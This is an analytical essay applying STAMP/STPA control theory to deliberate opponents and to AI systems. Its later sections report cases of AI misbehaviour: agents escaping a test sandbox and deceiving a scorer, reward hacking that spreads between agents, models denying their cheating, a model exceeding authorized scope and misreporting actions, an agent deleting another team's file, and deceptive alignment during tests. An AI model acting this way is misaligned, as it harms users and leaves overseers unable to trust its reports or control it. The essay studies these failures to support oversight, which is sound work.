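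Real inspections have gaps like this. The annual inspections at Shell Moerdijk, for example, consisted mainly of paperwork and a few spot checks. Nothing in Leveson's account suggests that Shell exploited this. But a company that wanted to could keep its documents in order while neglecting the plant, and such inspections could reveal the neglect only through spot checks that the company could not predict.

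### What Ashby's law leaves open

Ashby's *law of requisite variety* shows that, in one respect, a hostile disturbance does not require a more capable controller than a random disturbance does. "Variety" here means the number of different possibilities.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) presents the law as a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the entry where the row and column meet is the outcome. The law applies if no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that if R makes the same response to two different disturbances, the outcomes differ.

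Under this condition, nine disturbances and three responses leave at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 outcomes. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so R can produce it against at most three of the nine disturbances and needs at least three outcomes to cover all nine. Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, as *V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)*. In bits, the minimum is 3.17 − 1.58 = 1.58 (each figure rounded), which corresponds to three outcomes.

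For example, suppose a reactor gives off from 1 to 9 units of heat, always a whole number, and a pump has three settings, which remove 0, 3 or 6 units.

| Heat given off | Heat the pump removes | Heat left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

The pump reaches the minimum of three outcomes. A weaker pump that removes 0, 1 or 2 units can also reach this minimum, but its outcomes are 1, 4 and 7 units. If the reactor can tolerate no more than 3 units, only the first pump is safe. The law concerns only the number of outcomes, not whether they are dangerous, so a controller can have enough variety and still be unsafe.

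A designer can also reduce the variety needed. If the same outcome may appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum drops to 9 ÷ (3*k*), which for *k* = 3 is a single outcome. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to the same negligible effect, with an unarmored fencer, who has to parry each attack differently and so has to see it coming. This closely matches Leveson's distinction between passive and active controls, and it suggests that passive controls have an extra advantage against an opponent who can hide or disguise an attack.

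The proof does not depend on how D chooses a row. Ashby's disturbances include cold draughts and gusts of wind as well as a fencer's opponent, and he says that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it only concerns how a table can be arranged. The minimum of three outcomes is therefore the same whether or not D is hostile, although hostility matters in other ways.

**The choice of disturbance.** Suppose the pump's top setting removes only 5 units. The reactor then overheats only when it gives off 9 units, which leaves 4. If all nine heat loads are equally likely, the reactor overheats one time in nine, but an opponent who controls the load can make it overheat every time.

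In Ashby's game, R sees the disturbance before responding. If someone falsifies this feedback so that a load of 8 looks like 2, the pump removes nothing and all 8 units remain. Ashby says that a regulator can do no better than its capacity as a channel of communication, but a high-capacity channel can carry false readings as easily as true ones.

If someone jams the pump at one setting, the regulator R has one response instead of three, and the minimum number of outcomes rises from three to nine. The law still holds for the new table, but Ashby takes the table as given, calling it "the hard external world" or those internal matters that the regulator has to take for granted.

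Who moves last also matters. In Ashby's game, the regulator moves last. In the valve inspection, the technician moves last, responding to the routine the inspector has settled on. If the inspector could see where the fault was before deciding what to check, they would find it every time. So the same ten valves and nine checks can give a detection rate of 0, 90 or 100 percent, depending on what each side knows about the other's choice.

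Ashby was aware of this kind of problem. After discussing regulation, he turns to contests in which two sides respond to each other's moves, such as a predator and its prey. He notes that his table of outcomes is identical to the payoff matrix in game theory, and admits that he had not explicitly considered competing regulators until then. He also describes a player who changes strategy after an unsatisfactory result, which is a simple form of learning. He says little more about such contests because game theory was already too large a subject for his book. Leveson adopted Ashby's conditions for control, but does not seem to have used his discussion of contests.

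### Security without starting from the attacker

Young and Leveson (2013) address hostile components in *Systems thinking for safety and security* by extending STAMP to deliberate attacks. They shift attention from the threat to the system structure that let the system enter the vulnerable state the threat exploited. The analyst asks which states could lead to a loss and how to keep the system out of them, regardless of who or what might cause them.

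The resulting method, STPA-Sec, differs from STPA only in the last step, where analysts looking for the causes of unsafe commands also include deliberate ones, such as a forged sensor reading or a blocked signal. They do not need to know who the attackers are or what they want. In 2026 Leveson still holds that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition of safety and security, and wants security specialists to think beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out.

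Working in this order is practical because the list of losses is short, whereas the possible attackers are numerous and mostly unknown. Designers can change their own system but not an attacker's plans. If they prepare for one sophisticated attacker, they may also overlook a simple mistake that a much less capable one could use.

An incident in Leveson's lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, supports this approach, although nobody in it meant any harm. Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot, in a planned test, aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy. An antenna was in the dummy's way. The software was designed to substitute a better-placed missile in such cases, so it fired a live one. Nobody involved knew about this feature. Someone who did could have used it to shoot down an aircraft and make it look like an accident. A constraint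 that the software must never replace a dummy with a live missile would prevent both the accident and the attack, and engineers could identify it without imagining a saboteur.

Another accident in the slides fits less well. In 2012 a Red Wings Airlines Tu-204 landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that the switches for detecting weight on the wheels did not activate. The software therefore did not let the thrust reversers deploy. The pilots thought the reversers were working and increased engine power to stop faster, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

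The reversers must work on the ground and must not deploy in the air, whether the threat is an accident or an attack. But the two threats may require different controls to enforce this constraint. To guard against another soft landing, engineers could add a second way of detecting the ground, such as a radar that measures height. If each signal is wrong on 1 landing in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on about 1 landing in a million. But if both signals travel over the same data network, an attacker with access to it can falsify both on any landing.

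The claim that intent does not matter is therefore true of many constraints but not of the controls that enforce them. For example, the circuit that runs through an access door cuts the power whether a careless or a malicious person opens the door, but a malicious person can also bypass the circuit with a piece of wire. This is unlikely to happen by accident, so a designer who thinks only about accidents has little reason to prevent it.

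STPA has one advantage over methods that rank scenarios by probability. An analyst who multiplied the two error rates might dismiss a double error as too unlikely to matter, even though an attacker would try to cause exactly that. STPA keeps the scenario because it considers worst-case conditions. It offers less help with thinking up attacks, and some engineers who wanted to use it for security have added an explicit model of the attacker.

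### The disturbance as an opponent

Control theorists have treated disturbances as opponents for decades. In *robust control*, engineers design a controller to work for every disturbance within a known bound, instead of for the average one. In a *differential game*, two players with opposing goals continuously steer the same system. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, developed the theory in the 1950s to study problems such as how to catch an evading aircraft.

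The safe-set condition already works this way, since it requires a command that keeps the system safe for every *w* in *W*. In terms of the barrier function *h*, which is positive inside the safe region, it becomes

*max over u of (min over w of dh/dt) ≥ −αh*.

For each possible command, the engineer works out the most harmful disturbance, then chooses the command for which this worst case is least bad.

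Designing for the worst case can differ greatly from designing for the average. Suppose a vessel has a limit of 10 bar. Incoming gas raises the pressure by 0 to 0.5 bar a minute, and a vent can lower it by up to 0.4. If the inflow varies at random and averages 0.25 bar a minute, the vent can more than keep up, and the plant might run for years without trouble. An opponent who holds the inflow at its maximum raises the pressure by 0.1 bar a minute even with the vent fully open, and can take the vessel from 8 bar to its limit in 20 minutes. A designer who plans for the worst case can calculate in advance that the vent should be able to lower the pressure by 0.5 bar a minute.

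The same approach works against deliberately false feedback if the size of the error is limited. If a gauge can be wrong by at most 0.2 bar, a safety margin of 0.2 bar is enough even if an enemy chooses the error at every reading. But if the enemy can make the gauge show any number, no margin is enough, and the engineer has to find another source of information or a design that is safe without feedback, such as a vent that is always open.

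So worst-case methods don't need to assume that disturbances are independent or errors innocent, as long as the bounds are right. Whether a bound holds against an opponent depends on where it came from. If the supply pipe is too narrow to raise the pressure by more than 0.5 bar a minute, an opponent cannot exceed that rate without replacing the pipe. If the engineer merely noticed that the pressure had never risen faster than that, the reason may be only that nobody had tried to make it. The earlier relief valve trigger of 8.5 bar allowed for a rise of 0.5 bar a minute over three minutes. An opponent who found a way to raise the pressure by 0.8 bar a minute could reach 10.9 bar before the valve opened.

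Worst-case design also usually reduces a plant's output or makes it more expensive to build, because the plant must withstand anything an enemy might do to it and not only the weather.

### An opponent inside the control structure

Both replies are easiest to defend when the opponent is an outsider with limited access. They are harder to defend when the opponent is a plant manager inside the control structure, who receives the regulator's commands and supplies much of its feedback. Suppose the manager's bonus depends on costs, and the regulator requires the plant to service all ten valves every year. The manager wants to avoid paying for some of the servicing but does not want an explosion.

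An analyst using STPA-Sec would probably notice that the manager could falsify the service records, and might recommend that an inspector open the valves. The manager then learns which valve the inspector always leaves out. The regulator starts choosing the valves at random, but sends the plant the list a week ahead, giving the manager time to service only those nine. When the regulator stops sending the list, the manager points to years of clean inspections and argues that five valves per visit would be enough. If the regulator agrees, its chance of finding a neglected valve drops from 90 percent to 50 percent.

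The constraint stayed the same throughout. An analyst could have found each of these gaps with STPA, and may find them in time by repeating the analysis after every change. But to guess which gap the manager will use next, the analyst has to consider what the manager wants, knows and can do. Young and Leveson hoped to need less of this information about intent. Their approach is a good way to decide what to protect, but it does not show how long the protection will last against someone who is studying it.

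Worst-case control has a different difficulty here, because *W* is now everything the manager's position allows rather than a range of pressures. It includes deciding who talks to the inspector and how much time the technicians get. Nobody can list all of these actions, and the manager will keep finding new ones. If the engineer instead assumes that the manager might do anything, almost no state of the plant is safe, because the manager could turn off the cooling. A better calculation will not solve this, so the company has to reduce what the manager can do alone, for example by requiring a second person to approve any change to the cooling.

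Feedback also becomes harder to interpret when the people who send it learn how the regulator uses it. Suppose 20 of 100 plants have a serious fault. If every plant reports honestly, the regulator receives 80 clean reports, all of them true. If it punishes reported faults so heavily that 18 of the 20 faulty plants hide them, it receives 98 clean reports, 18 of them false. The plants are as dangerous as before, but a regulator that believed the reports might conclude that the punishments were working.

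The manager's argument for fewer checks changes what the regulator does, which breaks the assumption that control runs one way. A STAMP diagram would show this argument as feedback from the plant to the regulator. A second loop, with the manager as the controller and the regulator as the controlled process, would be more informative. Ashby's four conditions for control then apply to the manager, who needs a goal, a way to influence the regulator, a model of how it behaves and a way to observe it.

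This suggests that the regulator can intervene by trying to deprive the manager of any of the four. A random draw makes the manager's model less reliable, and an unannounced visit gives the manager less to observe. Writing the number of checks into law removes one means of influence. Fines and bonuses act on the goal. Suppose the manager saves 10,000 euros by neglecting one valve. With nine random checks, a fine of more than about 11,100 euros makes neglect unprofitable on average. With five checks, the fine has to be more than 20,000 euros. If the inspector always leaves out the same valve, no fine is large enough, because the manager can neglect that valve without ever being fined.

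Some of these measures are hard to reconcile with Leveson's advice to tell people where the boundaries of safe behavior are. A regulator that explains what it looks for helps honest managers, but dishonest ones can use the explanation to find the gaps. For the valve inspection, a reasonable compromise is for the regulator to publish the standard every valve must meet and the fact that it chooses valves at random, and to keep only the day's list secret.

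## STAMP applied to AI systems that may have goals of their own

A company could have an AI system run a plant instead of a manager. A regulator would have much the same worries about the AI as about a manager, such as whether its reports are accurate and whether it behaves differently during an inspection.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made an early case for applying Leveson's ideas to AI, drawing seven lessons from her work. His case did not depend on the worry that AI systems may have goals of their own. He argued that designers cannot make an AI system safe through choices about the model or algorithm alone. A hazard analysis must also cover how people use the system, whom it affects and which institutions oversee it. This applies even to a program that only scores loan applications, since the same program may be harmless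 in one setting and harmful in another.

*AI agents* are programs, built on large AI models, that work through a task in many steps and choose the steps themselves. An agent has an assigned goal, such as repairing a software fault, and may also have a goal of its own, such as getting a higher test score. It can have such a goal without having feelings about it, just as a company can.

### An AI inside the controlled process

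Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use STPA to list ways people could lose control of an AI. They assume a human controller who sends commands to a process containing an AI and receives feedback from it. They cover only the period when the system is in use, and leave out the higher levels of management and regulation, AIs that interact with one another, and people who try to undermine the controls. The table summarizes their findings for each part of this control loop.

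| Part of the control loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| The controller's rules for acting | The safety constraints are missing or too vague, people relax them too soon, or the AI acts faster than a person can respond |
| The controller's process model | The controller is wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or about how it will behave in new conditions |
| The controlled process | The AI does not carry out a command |
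| Commands and feedback | A command arrives late, or the AI supplies misleading information |

Several of these problems can arise even if the AI has no goal of its own. A company that relaxes a rule because a year has passed without an accident makes the same mistake as the manager who kept lengthening the service interval for a valve. People may also refuse to switch off an AI because their business depends on it, in which case its usefulness alone weakens their control over it.

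Whatever its aim, an AI agent can act too fast for a supervisor to prevent a loss. A supervisor might need a minute to notice a mistake and stop the agent, and an agent that takes ten actions a second takes 600 in that minute. If 50 actions are enough to cause a loss, the supervisor will be too late. The designers need a control that does not depend on a person's reaction, such as a limit of 40 actions a minute.

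To try out their list, Barrett and colleagues imagine an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read the messages of terrorism suspects. The agent flags any conversation in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and human intelligence officers then take over. The controllers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and they can change the terms that trigger a flag, update the agent, or take it out of service. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Barrett and colleagues found their list straightforward to apply, but they wrote both the list and the case, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

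### A wrong goal recorded as a wrong belief

When an AI pursues the wrong goal, Barrett and colleagues often record an error in the controller's process model rather than a fault in the AI. The controller is mistaken about which goal the AI is pursuing, so it lets the AI keep running. The unsafe control action is switching the AI off too late or not at all.

One way the controller can be wrong is that its training rewarded something slightly different from what the designers wanted, which researchers call *outer misalignment*. Suppose a company wants an AI to solve customers' problems but trains it with a reward for every complaint that stays closed for a week. In the company's tests, customers with unsolved problems always complain again, so the AI can keep a complaint closed only by solving the problem. In real use, some customers give up, and an AI that pursues closed complaints can keep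 more of them closed by discouraging customers. A thousand more tests with persistent customers would not reveal this, just as rigorous tests of the Ariane 5 units did not reveal what would happen on an untested trajectory.

In *inner misalignment*, the designers reward the right thing, but the AI learns to pursue something else that coincided with it during training. In *deceptive alignment*, the AI recognizes when people are testing it and behaves well until they stop, which can make clean tests weaker evidence of safety. Suppose supervisors think an AI is equally likely to be harmless or to misbehave on 1 task in 100. If it would behave the same in tests as in real use, 300 clean tests reduce the chance that it is harmful from 50 percent to about 5 percent. The chance stays at 50 percent if a harmful AI would recognize every test and pass it.

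Recording a wrong goal as a wrong belief is useful in practice because it prompts the analyst to ask what the supervisors believe about the AI's goal, what evidence they have, and what they would see if they were mistaken. In the complaints example, an analyst who asked the last question might think of calling customers who had given up.

But correcting the belief may not make the system safe. At Three Mile Island, operators who knew that the relief valve was open could have stopped the leak. Supervisors who discover that their AI discourages customers still have to retrain or replace it, and they may not know how. If they keep using it because the company needs it, the system is still hazardous even though their process model is accurate.

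Barrett and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about how to classify an AI with different goals. They describe it as a problem in the controlled process, but their table lists it as a failure of the controller's process model. This inconsistency matters little to an analyst who uses the list as a set of prompts, but it matters more to a company deciding whether to spend money on retraining the AI or on informing the people who supervise it.

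### Four reasons an AI might disobey

Barrett and colleagues give four reasons why an AI might not carry out a command, and illustrate them with the agent that reads messages.

- **The AI understands the purpose of the system better than its controllers do.** They tell it to flag every conversation that contains a certain term. The agent learns that this would produce more false alarms than the officers could check, so it does not flag the term.
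- **It pursues only part of what they want.** It flags threats but leaves out its reasons, which the officers need before they can act.
- **It ranks their goals differently.** Its training put a high value on privacy, so it does not flag a conversation if the flag would identify the people in it.
- **It has separate goals.** The agent has come to pursue knowledge from the internet and from other agents. It picks up misinformation that a certain group is harmless, stops flagging that group's conversations, and hides this from the people who check its work.

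Only the last case clearly involves a goal of the AI's own. In the second and third cases, the agent pursues goals that its designers gave it, but incompletely or in the wrong order. The example of separate goals is also a little confusing, because the agent ignores the group because of a false belief, a mistake that a human officer who wanted only to prevent bombings could also make. The agent also hides what it is doing, which is a stronger sign of a conflicting goal.

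The privacy example also shows how much the analysis depends on its list of losses. The only loss listed is the explosion, so an agent that protects privacy can appear only as a danger. If the people whose messages the agency reads had helped write the list, it might also have included a serious invasion of privacy. The analysts would then have had two conflicting constraints, as with the train doors, and somebody would have had to decide openly which takes priority.

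An AI that rightly refuses a hazardous command is the hardest case to classify. According to Barrett and colleagues, people lose control of a system when it no longer stays within its safety constraints. By that definition, refusing preserves control and obeying would lose it. But they also quote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". By that definition, the refusal looks like an early sign of losing control. Analysts using STAMP can account for both views by treating "nobody can shut down the AI" as a separate hazard, which exists even while the AI is doing good work.

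Human operators pose the same problem, since they have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring unsuitable procedures. Good and bad refusals can look alike to a controller. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are hazardous, and an AI refuses 9 of them but also wrongly refuses 1 percent of the other 990, or about 10 commands. About 99 percent of its decisions are right, but slightly more than half of its refusals are mistakes.

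In the example of the unsuitable term, the controllers see from their samples that the agent is skipping conversations. They may then force it to comply, which increases the danger. They would do better if the agent told them about the false alarms, because they could then count the alarms themselves and drop the term. An AI with goals of its own might give a false reason, so this helps only when people can check the reason without relying on the AI.

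An agent that appears to obey can also mislead its controllers. Barrett and colleagues describe an agent that flags the right conversations because doing so currently suits its own goals, not because anyone told it to. Its controllers see it doing what they commanded and conclude that their commands work. They discover the mistake only when they issue a new command and the agent does not respond as they expected.

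### Whether STAMP extends to such systems

Barrett and colleagues are hopeful about extending STAMP to AI because it already covers people. They point out that humans and AI models both use very large neural networks that nobody fully understands, that both may deceive, and that a chief executive controls thousands of people whose combined abilities far exceed the executive's own. They cite Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent and found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

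They limit their claims. Their framework does not address alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, or whether anyone should build more capable systems. They leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people, and they did not compare STPA with other methods. The omission of alignment matters most in practice, because their analysis can show what might follow from a wrong goal but does not cover training, where many of the remedies lie.

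The comparison with a chief executive is weaker than it first appears. Executives benefit from having employees who want different things, watch one another, and can complain to a regulator. A thousand copies of one AI model share the same training, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. A second copy used to check the first may therefore fail in the same way, as the identical backup unit did on Ariane 5. Barrett and colleagues themselves say that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive.

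A more serious objection is that an AI with general abilities can act on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. It may write the reports that managers read, do much of the research on its successor, and influence what voters and legislators believe. It could do these things because somebody told it to or because they served a goal of its own. Each of these activities can also weaken the next safeguard. If AI takes over a company's research, for example, fewer people are left who might notice a problem and object, which makes it easier to hand over more of the work. On this view, people would lose control gradually, and both security engineers and safety engineers would need to work on preventing it.

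An incident in July 2026 supports part of this objection. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to corrupt the feedback by deceiving the program that scored them. As far as this account goes, they did not try to influence managers or regulators. They may also have been pursuing the goal that people gave them, a high score, so an AI can act on its controllers without having any other goal.

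An analyst can accept this objection and still use STAMP. Controlled components already try to influence their controllers, as when companies lobby their regulators, and the analyst can represent an AI doing this by drawing a second loop with the AI as the controller and the people above it as the controlled process. But Barrett and colleagues consider only a single loop, with no higher levels or groups of agents, which excludes most of these cases. Their results therefore have little bearing on the situations that worry the objectors most.

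Barrett and colleagues also think the analysis is worthwhile because, if it shows that nobody could control a proposed AI, the designers learn that they should not build it. Control engineers already accept such results. For some machines, the set *C* of states in which a controller can guarantee safety is empty, and the right response is to change the machine.

An engineer can calculate *C* for a pressure vessel because the equations and the worst disturbance are known, but nobody has such equations for an advanced AI. Analysts may fail to find an adequate control structure even though one exists, and a structure that looks adequate on paper may not work. STPA is more convincing about particular arrangements. For instance, it can show that a plan to have a person stop the fast agent fails, because the calculation requires only the agent's speed, the supervisor's reaction time and the number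 of actions that cause harm. The company may still continue the project, since the people who commission the analysis may have invested heavily in building the AI.

### What cheating reveals about goals

Much of the evidence about an AI's goals comes from its behavior. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests released in December 2026, includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tests each model in 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Across 20 models, the lowest rate was 0.8 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

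The range shows that AI agents do not inevitably cheat often. Rates also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, cheated in only 8.0 percent of runs. But the figures are imprecise. The 4.1 percent rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

An average over scenarios can also hide how a system would perform in the worst case, as with the inspector who skipped the valve at the top of the ladder. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an average of 0.8 percent. Anyone who used it mainly for tasks like that one would see it cheat up to 25 times as often as the average suggests.

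The rates are even weaker evidence of why an agent cheated. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent may have pursued free space regardless of the harm to anyone else, or wrongly concluded that nobody needed the file. A list of the files in use would correct the mistaken belief, but it might not stop an agent that disregards harm to others.

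An agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Testing agents one at a time may therefore greatly understate how often they cheat in a group. This is another reason to be cautious about an analysis that covers only one AI.

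Vaid's results are also weak evidence about agents' goals. An agent that wanted only to have its work accepted would copy accepted cheats and avoid rejected ones. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labeled "accepted", but most also copied one labeled "rejected". Acceptance apparently makes some difference, but imitation probably explains much of the behavior. In either case, marking a cheat as rejected is a weak control on its own. The influence of an accepted cheat can also carry over to other work. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to copy, 70 percent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen none.

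Cheating also distorts what people believe about an AI's abilities. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem able to do a difficult task when it has only found a way around it. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of overestimate in their list because people may then give the AI work it cannot do.

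Supervisors cannot get reliable feedback just by asking a model what it did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials are strong evidence that a model's account of its own actions is poor feedback, but weaker evidence that the model intends to deceive, because a model can also misdescribe its actions when it gains nothing by doing so.

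An agent's behavior after people respond would be better evidence of a goal than a single cheating rate, which, high or low, cannot distinguish a goal from a misunderstanding. An agent that misunderstood the task should stop once someone explains it. If an agent instead finds a new way to reach the same forbidden result each time its controllers block the old one, it is behaving like the manager who cut the time for each service after losing control of the interval.

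### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope people had authorized, and the other whether it reported the actions it had taken. In STAMP terms, the first tests whether the controlled process obeys its constraints, and the second tests its feedback.

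In this decision, the control loop worked. The company measured the model's behavior, compared it with a standard, and held the model back, even though people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Barrett and colleagues worry that people will be unwilling to restrict an AI they depend on. That did not happen here, though withholding a new model is probably easier than withdrawing one that millions of people already use.

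The results show how the model behaved, but its goals remain uncertain. An agent that exceeds its authority may be pursuing something its users do not want, or it may be trying too hard to finish the task they gave it. The inaccurate reports are more worrying because they would make either problem harder to detect. The episode also provides little evidence about models that pass such tests. The tests stop a model that misbehaves visibly, but would not stop one that recognized them and behaved well while being tested.

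### Reading internal activity as feedback

Developers would have better feedback if they could identify an AI's goals without relying on its words or actions. Unlike a company's regulator, they can record everything that happens inside the component. But these records are hard to interpret because a large model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate the numbers into text. One AI model writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and another tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

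Anthropic researchers used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with independent methods. If an AI recognizes tests, 300 clean results could be much weaker evidence of safety. But an AI can recognize a test without behaving differently because of it, and neither the recognition nor a change in behavior would show what the AI was trying to achieve.

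In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, had moved away from trying to explain those workings completely. The team now concentrates on uses of interpretability that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Engineers at both companies have therefore put aside, at least for now, the hope of a complete explanation that would reveal an AI's goals.

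Lindsey thinks partial readings of models' internal activity are becoming more necessary. Supervisors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and use tools that monitor internal activity directly.

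The testing matters because text descriptions of internal activity can mislead. Like the light at Three Mile Island, they track something slightly different from what people want to know. The training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the numbers, not directly for being true. A description of the model trying to deceive someone is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Developers also have to be careful about retraining a model until the descriptions look harmless, because this might change the descriptions without changing the behavior.

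Researchers can test the method on models whose flaws they already know, much as engineers check a pressure gauge by connecting it to a known pressure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the method to AI agents investigating a model that had been deliberately trained to misbehave, and these agents did better than agents using other methods. But such a model may not resemble one that developed a bad goal by accident, for which nobody knows in advance what the method should find.
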